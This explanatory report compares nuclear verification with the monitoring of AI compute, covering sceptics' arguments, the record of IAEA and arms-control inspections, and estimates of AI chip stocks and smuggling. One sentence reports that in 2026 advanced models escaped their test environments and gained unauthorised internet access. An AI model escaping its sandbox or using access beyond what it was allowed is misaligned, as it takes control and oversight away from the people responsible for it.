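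Verification is a dominant theme in the works Hatz reviewed, and several stress how difficult it would be for AI. As a counterpoint, Hatz presents Baker's argument that the difficulties might be manageable. Her review is weak evidence about expert opinion, because she included only works that engage closely with a nuclear case and make recommendations about AI. More usefully, she finds that many scholars respond to the difficulty by concluding that governments should control chips, because software is so hard to inspect. Sceptics and optimists agree on this but disagree about how much a monitor can learn from the chips.

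The sceptics' various points combine into an argument with five premises:

| Premise | What it mainly makes harder |
|---|---|
| No physical constant fixes how much compute is dangerous | Defining a violation |
| The same chips do permitted and forbidden work | Observing what a known site is doing |
| Millions of chips are already in private hands | Observing where all the chips are |
| Anyone who has a model can copy it | Observing the spread of finished models |
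| AI is commercially valuable | Agreeing to limits |

### Where to draw the line

No physical constant determines where to set a compute threshold. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published in AI Frontiers, Horowitz and Kahn (2025) doubt that AI has a strategic threshold either. They argue that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even an old, crude one transforms its position. They compare AI to electricity or the combustion engine, whose value to a state rises steadily with performance. If so, there is no obvious point at which to set a limit. They accept that superintelligence might one day create such a point by giving whoever built it a lasting lead, but they call the concept ambiguous and unproven.

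The contrast is less sharp than they make it. Their own example is the 2025 Israeli and American strikes on the Iranian nuclear sites at Natanz and Fordow. Iran had no nuclear weapon at the time, but other governments were worried about how close it was to having one, which is a matter of degree.

Arms-control treaties also contain many arbitrary limits. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and 140 or 160 would have worked about as well. An arbitrary limit can work if its effect stays the same. A kiloton is as destructive now as it was in 1974, but a compute limit weakens as algorithms improve, so a developer could obey it and still produce a model that it was meant to prevent. *Proving the Negative* rightly separates this problem from the problem of finding a secret cluster, because perfect surveillance of every chip would not solve it.

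This premise, then, is about definition, though it becomes a problem of observation as well if negotiators keep lowering the limit.

### Permitted and forbidden work on the same chips

Horowitz and Kahn's broadest objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, with uses in almost every industry, most of them unrelated to weapons. Nuclear power also has civilian uses, but it supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons are nuclear technology's most important application in international politics.

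Optimists can reply that nuclear energy is dual-use too. The IAEA has inspected enrichment plants and reactors for decades without asking states to give up nuclear power. On this view, a technology's peaceful uses are the reason to have inspectors.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that both technologies are dual-use but say that only nuclear technology has hard lines between peaceful and military use. A country can run nuclear power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. Klyman and Piliero write that these partners receive fuel for light-water reactors and agree not to enrich uranium or use heavy-water reactors. No comparable line separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one. A model that helps chemists design medicines might also help a terrorist make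 a nerve agent.

They overstate how clearly civilian and military nuclear work can be separated. They say that separating plutonium has no peaceful purpose, but France does it to make new fuel for power stations. Their AI examples concern how people use a finished model, which would matter for a treaty that banned harmful uses. A treaty that limited training could set quite a clear threshold, for instance 10²⁵ FLOP, regardless of the model's purpose.

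The optimists' reply therefore deals with much of the problem of defining what to monitor. Observing it remains a problem because chips, unlike enriched uranium, carry no trace of what their owner did with them.

Biotechnology may be a closer comparison than nuclear power. *Proving the Negative* draws on work by the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe, who ask how easily observers can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and how deeply the military uses are embedded in civilian industry. Missile silos are large, fixed and fairly easy to recognise. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and it stands in a factory full of unrelated commercial secrets. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system. Disputes over trade secrets, defensive research and export controls helped prevent one, and the nature of the equipment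 made those disputes worse. A large AI cluster falls between the silo and the fermenter. Its power supply and cooling are easy to see, but the same machines may serve ordinary customers, permitted research, an intelligence agency and an army.

If the chips were switched off, inspectors would not have to tell these uses apart, but all permitted work would also stop, and governments would be less likely to agree to it.

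### Chips in private hands

States designed and built nuclear weapons and still control them tightly, while private companies with strong commercial motives build most AI and move faster than governments can regulate them. This difference in ownership is one of the main contrasts that the nuclear policy specialists Panda and LaRoche draw in their 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval Politika published in Russian translation. Klyman and Piliero report that companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two.

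Panda and LaRoche also state that nuclear materials are much easier to track and account for than the components of AI. This is true of algorithms and data, but less clear for chips, because inspectors can count them one by one.

AI chips are hard to monitor because the existing stock is large and has many smaller or unidentified owners, not because the chips are privately owned. Private companies also own many nuclear power stations, and the IAEA inspects them under agreements with the state. A government can order companies to report their hardware, and listed companies already tell investors a good deal about their spending, which a secret military programme would not do.

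A cheat could also take advantage of there being many owners by spreading one training run over several companies or countries, so that each part looks small enough to be legal. *Proving the Negative* calls this a problem of accounting and attribution. Inspectors might visit every site involved and still not see that the separate jobs belonged together. Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem, since a state could take a little material from each of several plants, but each theft would leave that plant short of material.

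Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI has no "excludable" input, one that a few suppliers can keep from everyone else. They describe the nuclear regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that others can't get elsewhere. They accept that compute comes closest to such an input. But smugglers have taken Nvidia chips into China on a large scale, and Horowitz and Kahn expect Chinese companies to reproduce the supply chain eventually because the economic rewards are great.

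Horowitz and Kahn's objection is mostly about control. A cartel fails once a rival can make its own chips, but monitoring only requires knowing about those chips, and inspectors could count them if the rival let them into its factories. The objection is therefore much stronger against a plan to deny chips to China than against an agreement that China has joined. The smuggling is a problem for both, because chips that evade export controls are also missing from the records.

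### Copying a finished model

*Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* (Sherman, 2026) says that export controls on software and data have historically done far worse than controls on physical goods. Klyman and Piliero explain why AI models are similarly hard to control. A country that helped another build a nuclear industry would have to move reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists across borders, and intelligence agencies would probably notice. An AI model is a set of files that anyone can download once its developer publishes it, and users can cheaply remove its safety restrictions with a little more training.

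Copying also defeats the basic method of nuclear accounting, which is to check for missing material. Inspectors may detect a theft of plutonium by comparing a plant's stock with its records, but copying a model leaves the original in place. They would need to catch the transfer itself or find the copy in use.

Sceptics sometimes extend this point to knowledge in general. Horowitz and Kahn write that people can copy and share technical knowledge indefinitely, whereas nuclear technology depends on finite raw materials. But people can copy nuclear knowledge too. One study in Hatz's review describes how Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project. Non-proliferation can survive such leaks because a bomb design is useless without fissile material. An AI model, however, is the finished product, and whoever receives it needs only enough chips to run it. Hatz cites a study that favours controls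 on computing hardware but lists the release of a trained model as one limit of comparing compute with uranium, because such a release has no direct nuclear parallel.

How much copying matters depends on what an agreement forbids. Copying makes compliance almost impossible to monitor if the agreement restricts who may possess powerful models. If it instead restricts the training of new models, copying an old one is not a violation, although the recipient might improve the copy with far less compute than the original took to create.

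### The cost of restraint

Governments guard nuclear weapons closely to prevent unauthorised use. AI companies, by contrast, make money by getting their products to as many customers as possible, as War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* observes. Limiting AI would therefore reduce revenue and economic growth, and companies and governments would weigh those losses against a danger that many of them consider unproven.

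AI's commercial value makes agreement harder, and it can also make observation harder by giving people a reason to evade the rules. Horowitz and Kahn note that export controls encourage buyers to look for substitutes, which is similar to *The Economist*'s concern about hidden chips. The commercial loss depends on what is forbidden, though. A ban on only the largest training runs would leave companies free to sell the models they already have.

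Panda and LaRoche add that AI has had no event like the bombing of Hiroshima to turn fear into political action. In 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta reported that advanced models had escaped their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the internet. Panda and LaRoche think these incidents are too ambiguous and too remote from most people's lives to sustain the political pressure that lasting oversight would need.

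They also think admirers of the nuclear order give it too much credit. South Korea and Taiwan abandoned early weapons programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland abandoned theirs because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea were determined to build weapons and did so. These cases mostly show why states chose or gave up the bomb, and are little evidence of whether inspectors could see what those states were doing. They weaken the claim that nuclear institutions are a proven model for AI, but they don't show that AI is harder to monitor. If nuclear monitoring has achieved less than people suppose, AI monitoring has a lower standard to match.

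Rivals may also lack a common interest in limits on AI. *Proving the Negative* describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China declare their large training runs in advance, so that neither takes the other by surprise. A government that expected to fall behind might welcome the warning, but one that expected to win a lasting advantage would have little reason to give it, and no monitoring technology would change that. Some nuclear agreements rested on each side's acceptance that the other could destroy it, and there may be no equivalent for AI.

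IPG-Journal disagrees with the sceptics, arguing that the main obstacle to controlling AI weapons is a lack of political will and that nuclear weapons are not necessarily easy to verify just because they are physical and countable. The inspections under New START resulted from decades of negotiation. Panda and McKeon also consider politics, rather than technology, the main obstacle to strong nuclear verification. Willing governments could open known data centres, share records and test the riskiest models together. But this would help much less against a government that signed in bad faith and kept some of its chips off the register, or against a copied model that neither government knew about.

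## How well nuclear monitoring has worked

Several governments have pursued nuclear weapons while inspectors were visiting them. Baker cites a count of seven that did so as non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty: Iran (which denies it), Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. None of them built a weapon while it was a member, and only North Korea has built one since.

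Baker reviewed how well monitoring coped with such attempts under three groups of nuclear agreements: non-proliferation, limits on American and Russian weapons, and test bans. He concluded that the strongest widely used system in each group had no known major failure. These systems are IAEA safeguards with an Additional Protocol, the inspections under the INF, START I and New START treaties, and the worldwide network of stations that monitors for nuclear tests. Earlier and weaker systems did much worse. For example, the IAEA repeatedly failed to notice secret plants in states with a comprehensive safeguards agreement but no Additional Protocol.

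The agreements were never designed to find such plants. Experts say the negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find and report them, though Baker notes that the experts offer little evidence of this.

### What governments hid, and who found it

The IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, about twice a year through the 1980s and found nothing missing. heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! 350 inspectors for global nuclear safety* recounts that Iraq was also running secret enrichment facilities alongside its declared sites during this time. Some of this work took place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings the inspectors did not visit. Iraq mainly enriched uranium with huge electromagnets, a method that American scientists had used in the 1940s and other countries considered obsolete.

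Iraq kept its uranium enrichment programme secret for most of a decade, and the programme was discovered because Iraq lost the Gulf War. The ceasefire terms of 1991 let inspectors go almost anywhere, and a defector and American intelligence told them where to look. That June, a team near Fallujah photographed lorries driving off with magnets used for enrichment while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. The discovery led governments to negotiate the Additional Protocol.

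Iraq also came close to testing the safeguards on declared material, the part of the system that had worked. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it planned to take the highly enriched fuel from its declared reactors and make a bomb before inspectors could react. The war stopped the project, and inspectors later accounted for the fuel. Iraq had begun to prepare a diversion, but Baker is just about right that no state has attempted to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a site under comprehensive safeguards. The IAEA now inspects material every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn it into a weapon. Baker notes that critics consider those intervals outdated, because modern technology enriches uranium much faster than was possible when the agency set them.

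North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992, and the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion in 1990. Inspectors wiped surfaces in the reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and sent the dust to laboratories. One form of plutonium slowly decays into the element americium, so the proportions of the two show roughly when the plutonium was separated. The samples pointed to several rounds of separation over about three years. American satellite photographs also showed what looked like two hidden waste stores.

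Inspectors caught North Korea's false declaration within months, a major success for safeguards, but they couldn't tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms. In February 1993, the IAEA asked for a special inspection of the nuclear waste stores. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Years of diplomacy delayed its departure until 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006.

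Syria hid a reactor from the IAEA for about six years. It started building the reactor around 2001 in the desert near Deir ez-Zor, inside a structure that disguised its shape. Israel obtained photographs of the interior and bombed the site in September 2007, and Syria then cleared away the wreckage. IAEA inspectors found uranium particles when they visited in 2008, but the agency did not conclude that the building had "very likely" been an undeclared reactor until 2011, almost four years after the bombing.

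Iran's secret work on centrifuges began in 1985, with designs from a Pakistani-led smuggling network. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group announced that Iran was building a large nuclear plant at Natanz, which American intelligence had probably already spotted. Inspectors first saw it in February 2003. The construction was not clearly a violation, because the original reporting rule required design information only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). However, Iran had already tested centrifuges with uranium it had not declared. Particles that inspectors collected at a workshop in Tehran helped to expose this, about 18 years after the secret work began.

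The American, British and French leaders revealed Iran's next enrichment plant, at Fordow, in September 2009. Iran had told the IAEA about it in a letter a few days earlier, presumably because it realised that the three governments already knew. Western intelligence agencies had watched the site, inside a mountain near Qom, for several years, and it did not yet contain any uranium.

The Additional Protocol did help inspectors find older nuclear activities in Iran. In 2019 and 2020 they used its access rights to take samples at three undeclared sites, and the IAEA found man-made uranium particles at all of them. Baker notes that other governments had supplied tips about at least some of the sites. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the IAEA judged that three undeclared locations, including two of those sampled, had belonged to a structured nuclear programme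 that lasted until the early 2000s. Inspectors could still detect the uranium more than 15 years after the programme ended, but that was much too late to give any warning.

Foreign intelligence, exiles or a lost war exposed the hidden plants in Iraq, Syria and Iran. Baker concludes that tips from intelligence agencies are irreplaceable, because the IAEA has no process for finding secret plants that is as thorough as its checks on declared ones. Inspectors have mostly confirmed suspicions with evidence that other governments would believe. Intelligence agencies find it hard to provide such evidence because they work in secret and for one side.

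### Reconstructing South Africa's stock

South Africa produced highly enriched uranium from 1978, built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. It hid the weapons from the public, but this did not violate a safeguards agreement because it had not yet joined the treaty. The IAEA then had to work out whether South Africa had declared everything that an unmonitored plant had made over more than a decade.

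Inspectors compared the declared stock with the plant's original operating records and with their own measurements of the leftover uranium. The figures did not balance at first, but after further analysis the IAEA concluded in 1993 that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have produced. By then President de Klerk had revealed the bombs, and a second team examined how South Africa had dismantled them.

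The South African case is the most encouraging precedent for accounting for AI chips sold before an agreement begins. But the South African government wanted the inspectors to succeed. It kept the records, handed them over and let inspectors visit any site they asked to see. North Korea did none of this, and its past production remained uncertain. Even in South Africa, inspectors found only that the numbers were consistent, and measurement errors across ten years of production could still conceal some uranium.

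### Counting missiles and detecting tests

Arms-control inspectors mostly had simpler things to count. The INF Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 km, so a single hidden missile would have been a violation. New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Each government told the other where its missiles, launchers and bombers were, and inspectors visited some of the declared bases to check. According to Baker, the INF, START I and New START treaties allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year.

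START I counted every missile of a given type as carrying the same number of warheads, whereas New START inspectors counted the warheads on individual missiles. New START also dropped the permanent monitors at missile factory gates, which negotiators had found expensive and not very useful. Under all three treaties, inspectors went only to declared sites, so satellites and spies had to find any others.

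Baker finds only one accusation of serious secret cheating under these treaties. In 2014, 26 years after the INF Treaty took effect, the United States accused Russia of testing a banned missile, which Russia denied. Baker tentatively counts this as a success for American intelligence, although he calls the timing ambiguous. The case is little help in judging the treaty's inspections, which had ended in 2001. Neither side is widely thought to have tried the most serious violation, keeping far more long-range weapons than the treaties allowed, so nobody knows whether the monitoring system would have detected it.

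New START's inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Washington and Moscow were left to monitor each other through satellites and other intelligence, as they had under their first arms agreements in 1972, but without the limits those agreements set.

The test-detection network has the clearest results. It detected all six of North Korea's announced nuclear tests, but these were not a hard trial because North Korea wanted the world to know about them. A state that wanted to hide a test would choose a much smaller explosion. The network's operators cannot ask to inspect the site of a suspected test because the treaty banning all tests has not come into force. Baker finds no clear case of any state breaking a test ban. The strongest candidate for a violation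 is a flash over the southern oceans in 1979, long before the network existed, and the evidence about it is mixed. Monitoring cost about $100 million in 2020.

### The IAEA's present scale

In 2025, the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications and collected nearly 1,000 samples, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 cameras, checked more than 24,000 seals and bought more than 2,800 commercial satellite images. The verifications covered over 1,400 facilities and other locations, according to the Egyptian news site Sada El-Balad, which cites the agency's annual statement. The agency reached a conclusion of some kind for 179 of 190 states. The other 11 had outdated agreements for states with little or no nuclear material, which give inspectors too few rights to reach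 a conclusion.

Inspectors spent over 14,000 days in the field in 2023, as Nuclear Engineering International reported, or between four and five days per verification. The IAEA does this cheaply. Baker gives the 2022 safeguards budget as about $150 million. The IAEA's *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027* puts the regular operating budget of the whole agency, which also works on nuclear safety, medicine and energy, at €436.1 million. Verification has usually taken more than a third of that budget, so it probably now costs around €160 million a year.

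The agency doesn't always receive what its members owe. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*, on the accounts for 2025, the European Union complained that members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's regular contributions. It called the size of the increase in unpaid contributions unprecedented and warned that the agency could run short of cash.

### Iran's enriched uranium since June 2025

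Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian nuclear sites almost every day. On 12 June, the IAEA's Board of Governors found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for not cooperating over the undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its inspections when the attacks began and by the end of the month had decided to withdraw all its inspectors. In July, Iran passed a law suspending cooperation. An agreement in Cairo that September set out how inspections could restart, but Iran cancelled it in November.

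The IAEA's June 2026 report gives its last estimate of Iran's enriched uranium as 9,874.9 kg on 13 June 2025, including 440.9 kg enriched to as much as 60 percent uranium-235. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 percent material, and the agency calculated the other 8 kg from the plants' operating history. At 60 percent, 440.9 kg contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities. SpaceWar likewise reported that the stock could in theory yield about ten bombs.

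The IAEA can no longer say how much uranium Iran has or where it is. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the uranium enriched to 60 percent probably survived the strikes of June 2025. In February 2026, the IAEA told Iran that satellite images showed vehicles regularly driving around the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored some of its most highly enriched uranium. The images couldn't show what was in the vehicles, and Iran refused the agency's request to inspect the tunnels. On 28 February, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and all inspections stopped.

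Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities. The IAEA judged that the strikes of June 2025 had left 13 of them untouched, but in its June 2026 report it could describe an inspection at only one site, the Bushehr power station. It returned to Bushehr in September, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That month, the IAEA's Board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for the first time in 20 years.

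Iran has declared four enrichment plants, and the IAEA has never inspected the one at Isfahan. Iran told the agency about this new plant in June 2025, but the attacks on Iran began before inspectors could go there. A year later, the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that the agency had grown more worried about it by 13 November.

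*Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times) covered that November report, in which the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, wrote that the agency had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the highly enriched uranium more than a year earlier. Continuity of knowledge is the unbroken chain of measurements, seals and camera footage that lets inspectors rely on an earlier count. Once the chain breaks, they have to find and measure everything again. Grossi could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, but he did not report finding that it had. Six days later, at a Board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* (Murphy, 2026).

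The IAEA began losing track of Iran's equipment much earlier, in February 2021, when Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and the agency also lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges. It has been unable to count Iran's centrifuges since then. Even if inspectors found all the old uranium, they would still have to find out whether Iran had built a plant they didn't know about.

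The Business Times reports that the US State Department is also seeking informants, offering up to $20 million and possible relocation for information about Iran's nuclear work. Iran responded that the offer might tempt IAEA inspectors to spy, and it accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' authority as cover for military strikes. Both rounds of attacks followed IAEA findings, so other governments may now see inspections as a risk to their security.

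### Whether Baker's finding survives

Baker's finding, taken literally, still holds, because his strongest non-proliferation system includes the Additional Protocol, which Iran stopped applying four years before the strikes. Iran also did not deceive the inspectors about the loss of access. Everyone knew about it at the time, and the IAEA has reported it every few months.

The finding rests on very little experience, though. Baker calls the Protocol nearly untested, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while applying one. He also says no state is known to have built a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant under a Protocol, but Fordow makes that a little uncertain. Iran says it chose the site in 2007, but satellite images show construction there between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006. Iran applied the Protocol voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006, so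 some of the early work may have happened under it, whatever the work's purpose was then.

Some failures may also have gone unnoticed, though Baker thinks there are probably few of these. A state that wants its weapons to deter an enemy has to let the enemy know about them, and a new government often reveals what the old one hid. These reasons apply better to finished weapons than to unfinished programmes, which a government can quietly abandon.

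Baker's test also leaves out what happened in Iran. He asks whether a violation escaped detection while the system was working, but a government can stop much of the monitoring. Nuclear inspectors have been very good at keeping track of declared material when the host government lets them in. They have been poor at finding secret plants without help from intelligence agencies, and they cannot force a state to readmit them, so AI monitoring would not have to be perfect to match that record.

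### How much certainty is enough

No monitoring system can be certain to catch every violation, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963, the two sides in the test-ban dispute disagreed over whether to have three or seven inspections a year. More than seven would still have given a little more assurance. War on the Rocks calls both figures political judgements, and neither came from a seismologist's calculation.

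The IAEA makes similar choices. It aims for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material from a declared site. With random sampling, raising the chance from 90 to 99 percent takes about twice as many measurements, and the agency has decided that the extra assurance isn't worth the additional measurements. The agency also chose its significant quantities. Some critics say a state could make a bomb with between an eighth and a half of the official amount, and an inspectorate that agreed with them would have to look for much smaller losses.

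During the debate over the INF Treaty, the American negotiator Paul Nitze argued that verification was effective if the United States would detect any militarily significant violation in time to respond and deny the other side the benefit. By this standard, a few hidden missiles might not matter, but a few hidden bombs in a country that had none certainly would. The required certainty also depends on how quickly the other side could gain from cheating.

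A government can accept weak monitoring if it thinks its rival has little reason to cheat. The Moscow Treaty of 2002, which limited American and Russian warheads, had no verification system of its own. American intelligence agencies concluded that they could not confidently verify Russia's compliance once START I expired, but they expected Russia to comply anyway because its arsenal was expensive to maintain. Domestic politics can also lead a government to demand more monitoring. New START required the two sides to share data from missile test flights because some senators insisted on it. According to Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator, the treaty didn't need the data.

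Panda and McKeon warn against planning for the worst case. The more destructive a technology is, the harder governments find it to dismiss the worst case. American planners never stopped worrying about a Soviet first strike, and Russian and Chinese planners worry about an American one today. When governments plan for the worst, uncertainty about a rival's abilities can encourage harmful behaviour. Imperfect monitoring can reduce that uncertainty, so comparing it only with perfect detection undervalues it.

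Their advice is harder to follow when a single missed violation could be disastrous. Someone who believes that one secret training run could end in human extinction will not be satisfied with a 90 percent chance of catching it, while someone who mainly wants warning that a rival is pulling ahead might accept a much lower chance. The two could agree on every fact about inspections and still disagree about whether AI monitoring was good enough.

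## Whether AI chips can be tracked from factory to data centre

Nuclear inspectors have done best at keeping track of declared material, and in one respect chips should be easier to track than plutonium. Chips leave the factory as finished, numbered objects, whereas plutonium moves through a reprocessing plant as a liquid or powder that operators have to weigh and sample. Inspectors could use almost the same material balance for chips, checking that the opening stock plus new chips, minus chips exported or destroyed, equals what they find in the racks.

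No such inspectorate exists. The published figures are estimates, which outsiders have built from company accounts, court papers and the Chinese black market.

### Counting objects and weighing material

Epoch AI's figures confirm that Koopmanschap and Barten's world total of 20.2 million is in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holding at around 5 million H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the world's total, which implies a world total of roughly 20 million. The number of physical chips is lower, and the gap widens as chips get faster. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s.

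If a violation needs 10,000 H100-equivalents, the lower of Baker's two assumed figures, it would take about 0.05 percent of the stock, or about 4,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. One significant quantity of plutonium (8 kg) is 0.1 percent of the roughly 8 tonnes that a plant like the one at Rokkasho in Japan would separate in a year. That plant is designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel annually, and spent fuel is about 1 percent plutonium.

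The two shares are similar, but inspectors can count chips, whereas they have to measure plutonium at the plant. A 1 percent measurement error there would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Counting separate objects avoids this kind of error. The IAEA already does this at ordinary power stations, where it counts numbered fuel assemblies, and a shortfall of one means that a particular assembly is missing.

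The comparison sets one plant's yearly output against the world's stock of chips, but a single data centre is a closer match for a single plant. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the OpenAI site at Abilene, Texas, held about 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. Ten thousand would be 2 percent of that, a loss that any competent stocktaking would reveal. A cheat would do better to take a few from each of many sites.

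Chips are harder to identify than plutonium, which inspectors can recognise by its radiation even if its container is mislabelled. A chip's serial number helps only if inspectors can tell that it belongs to the chip in front of them.

One rough balance has already been attempted, for Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore. According to Bloomberg's reporting, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) draws on, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, and Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 at its sites. In the notation used for plutonium, X is 136,000, PE is 86,000, and about 50,000 GPUs are unaccounted for. They may have gone to China or been in storage or in transit, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. With a register of serial numbers, someone could at least have asked Megaspeed about each missing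 GPU.

### Reconstructing the stock already sold

Koopmanschap and Barten say that 15.7 million units trace to an owning company, but this figure comes from Epoch's estimates of who bought the chips, not from following the chips themselves. Epoch starts from Nvidia's revenue and estimates how much of it came from each large customer. Nvidia has said several times that its biggest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch divides that half among them using analysts' estimates, then checks the result against each company's reported spending on equipment. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves to whichever company designed them.

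This is a reasonable way to estimate who owns what, but it is much too coarse to catch a diversion. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that in April 2026 Epoch found it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from the "Other" category, which had inflated the world total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or about 5 percent. This error, which came from one inconsistent set of data, was a hundred times the amount in the worked example.

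The "Other" category holds 3.36 million H100-equivalents, and its owners are mostly ordinary businesses. Epoch AI's *FAQ* lists dozens of smaller cloud companies, businesses that buy their own hardware, research laboratories, and projects backed by governments outside the United States. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could identify many of these owners, leaving roughly a million units with no known owner. Smuggled chips are probably in this category too, since Epoch assumes they went through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies rather than the biggest customers.

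Even the chip companies lose track of their products quite early. Nvidia records a sale when it delivers to its immediate customer, often a firm that assembles servers. The servers may then pass through a distributor before they reach a data centre. Epoch's ownership figures exclude the $21 billion of inventory that Nvidia held at the end of 2025.

Factory records could establish how many chips each company made, and probably their serial numbers. Finding where each chip is now would be harder, because nobody has to report a resale until an agreement begins. South Africa's uranium was easier to trace because one plant had made all of it, and one government had kept both the uranium and the records.

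The problem should shrink as newer chips outnumber the old ones, but perhaps more slowly than older figures implied. Epoch now finds that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the total stock of computing power grew at that rate, chips from the latest two years would make up about 84 percent of it (1 − 1/2.5²), compared with 91 percent at the earlier figure of 3.3-fold.

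### Estimates of smuggling into China

The best evidence on how chips leave the legal supply chain comes from American export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Allen told a committee of the House of Representatives in *Written Testimony* that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023. By mid-2024, journalists at The Information had interviewed members of eight smuggling networks, and there was evidence that each network had completed deals worth more than $100 million.

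The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, made the first careful estimate of how many chips are smuggled into China. Its central figure was 140,000 chips in 2024, with a 90 percent range of 20,000 to 800,000. CNAS multiplied the number of black-market sellers by the number of chips each one handled. Epoch, which reused these inputs, gives ranges of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips a year per seller. The geometric midpoints of those ranges are about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, for a total of 120,000. The CNAS range is wide mainly because nobody knows whether a typical seller moved hundreds of chips or thousands.

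CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers can claim any stock they like.

Epoch estimates the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first adds up the chips in indictments and press investigations, reduces the total for allegations that may be false, and scales it up for undetected smuggling. This gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The second extends CNAS's count of sellers and gives about 700,000. Epoch combines them into a central estimate of 660,000. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, had earlier estimated 452,000 by projecting the CNAS figure forward.

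| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | to end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | to end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The three estimates agree fairly well, but the later two build on the first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch's other approach is more independent but depends heavily on a guess that investigators and journalists have uncovered about a quarter of the diverted chips, with a range from 10 to 80 percent. Epoch bases this guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases, Megaspeed and the server maker Supermicro, account for about 90 percent of the roughly 282,000 H100-equivalents in the known cases.

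Epoch's central estimate is about 3 percent of the world's stock and about a third of all the computing power in China. It is also a fifth of the "Other" category, and the top of Epoch's range would be nearly half of that category.

SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, has since published a higher figure. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* reports that SemiAnalysis found more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China. SemiAnalysis did not give a number of chips. Tom's Hardware guessed that the figure was the chips' own rated power and calculated 1.5 million of one Blackwell model, which would be between 3 and 4 million H100-equivalents. But if the 1.5 gigawatts includes the power used by the other equipment in the server halls, it would be about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, based on Epoch's figures for Abilene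 (864 per megawatt). That is within Epoch's range. SemiAnalysis has not published enough of its method to show which reading is correct.

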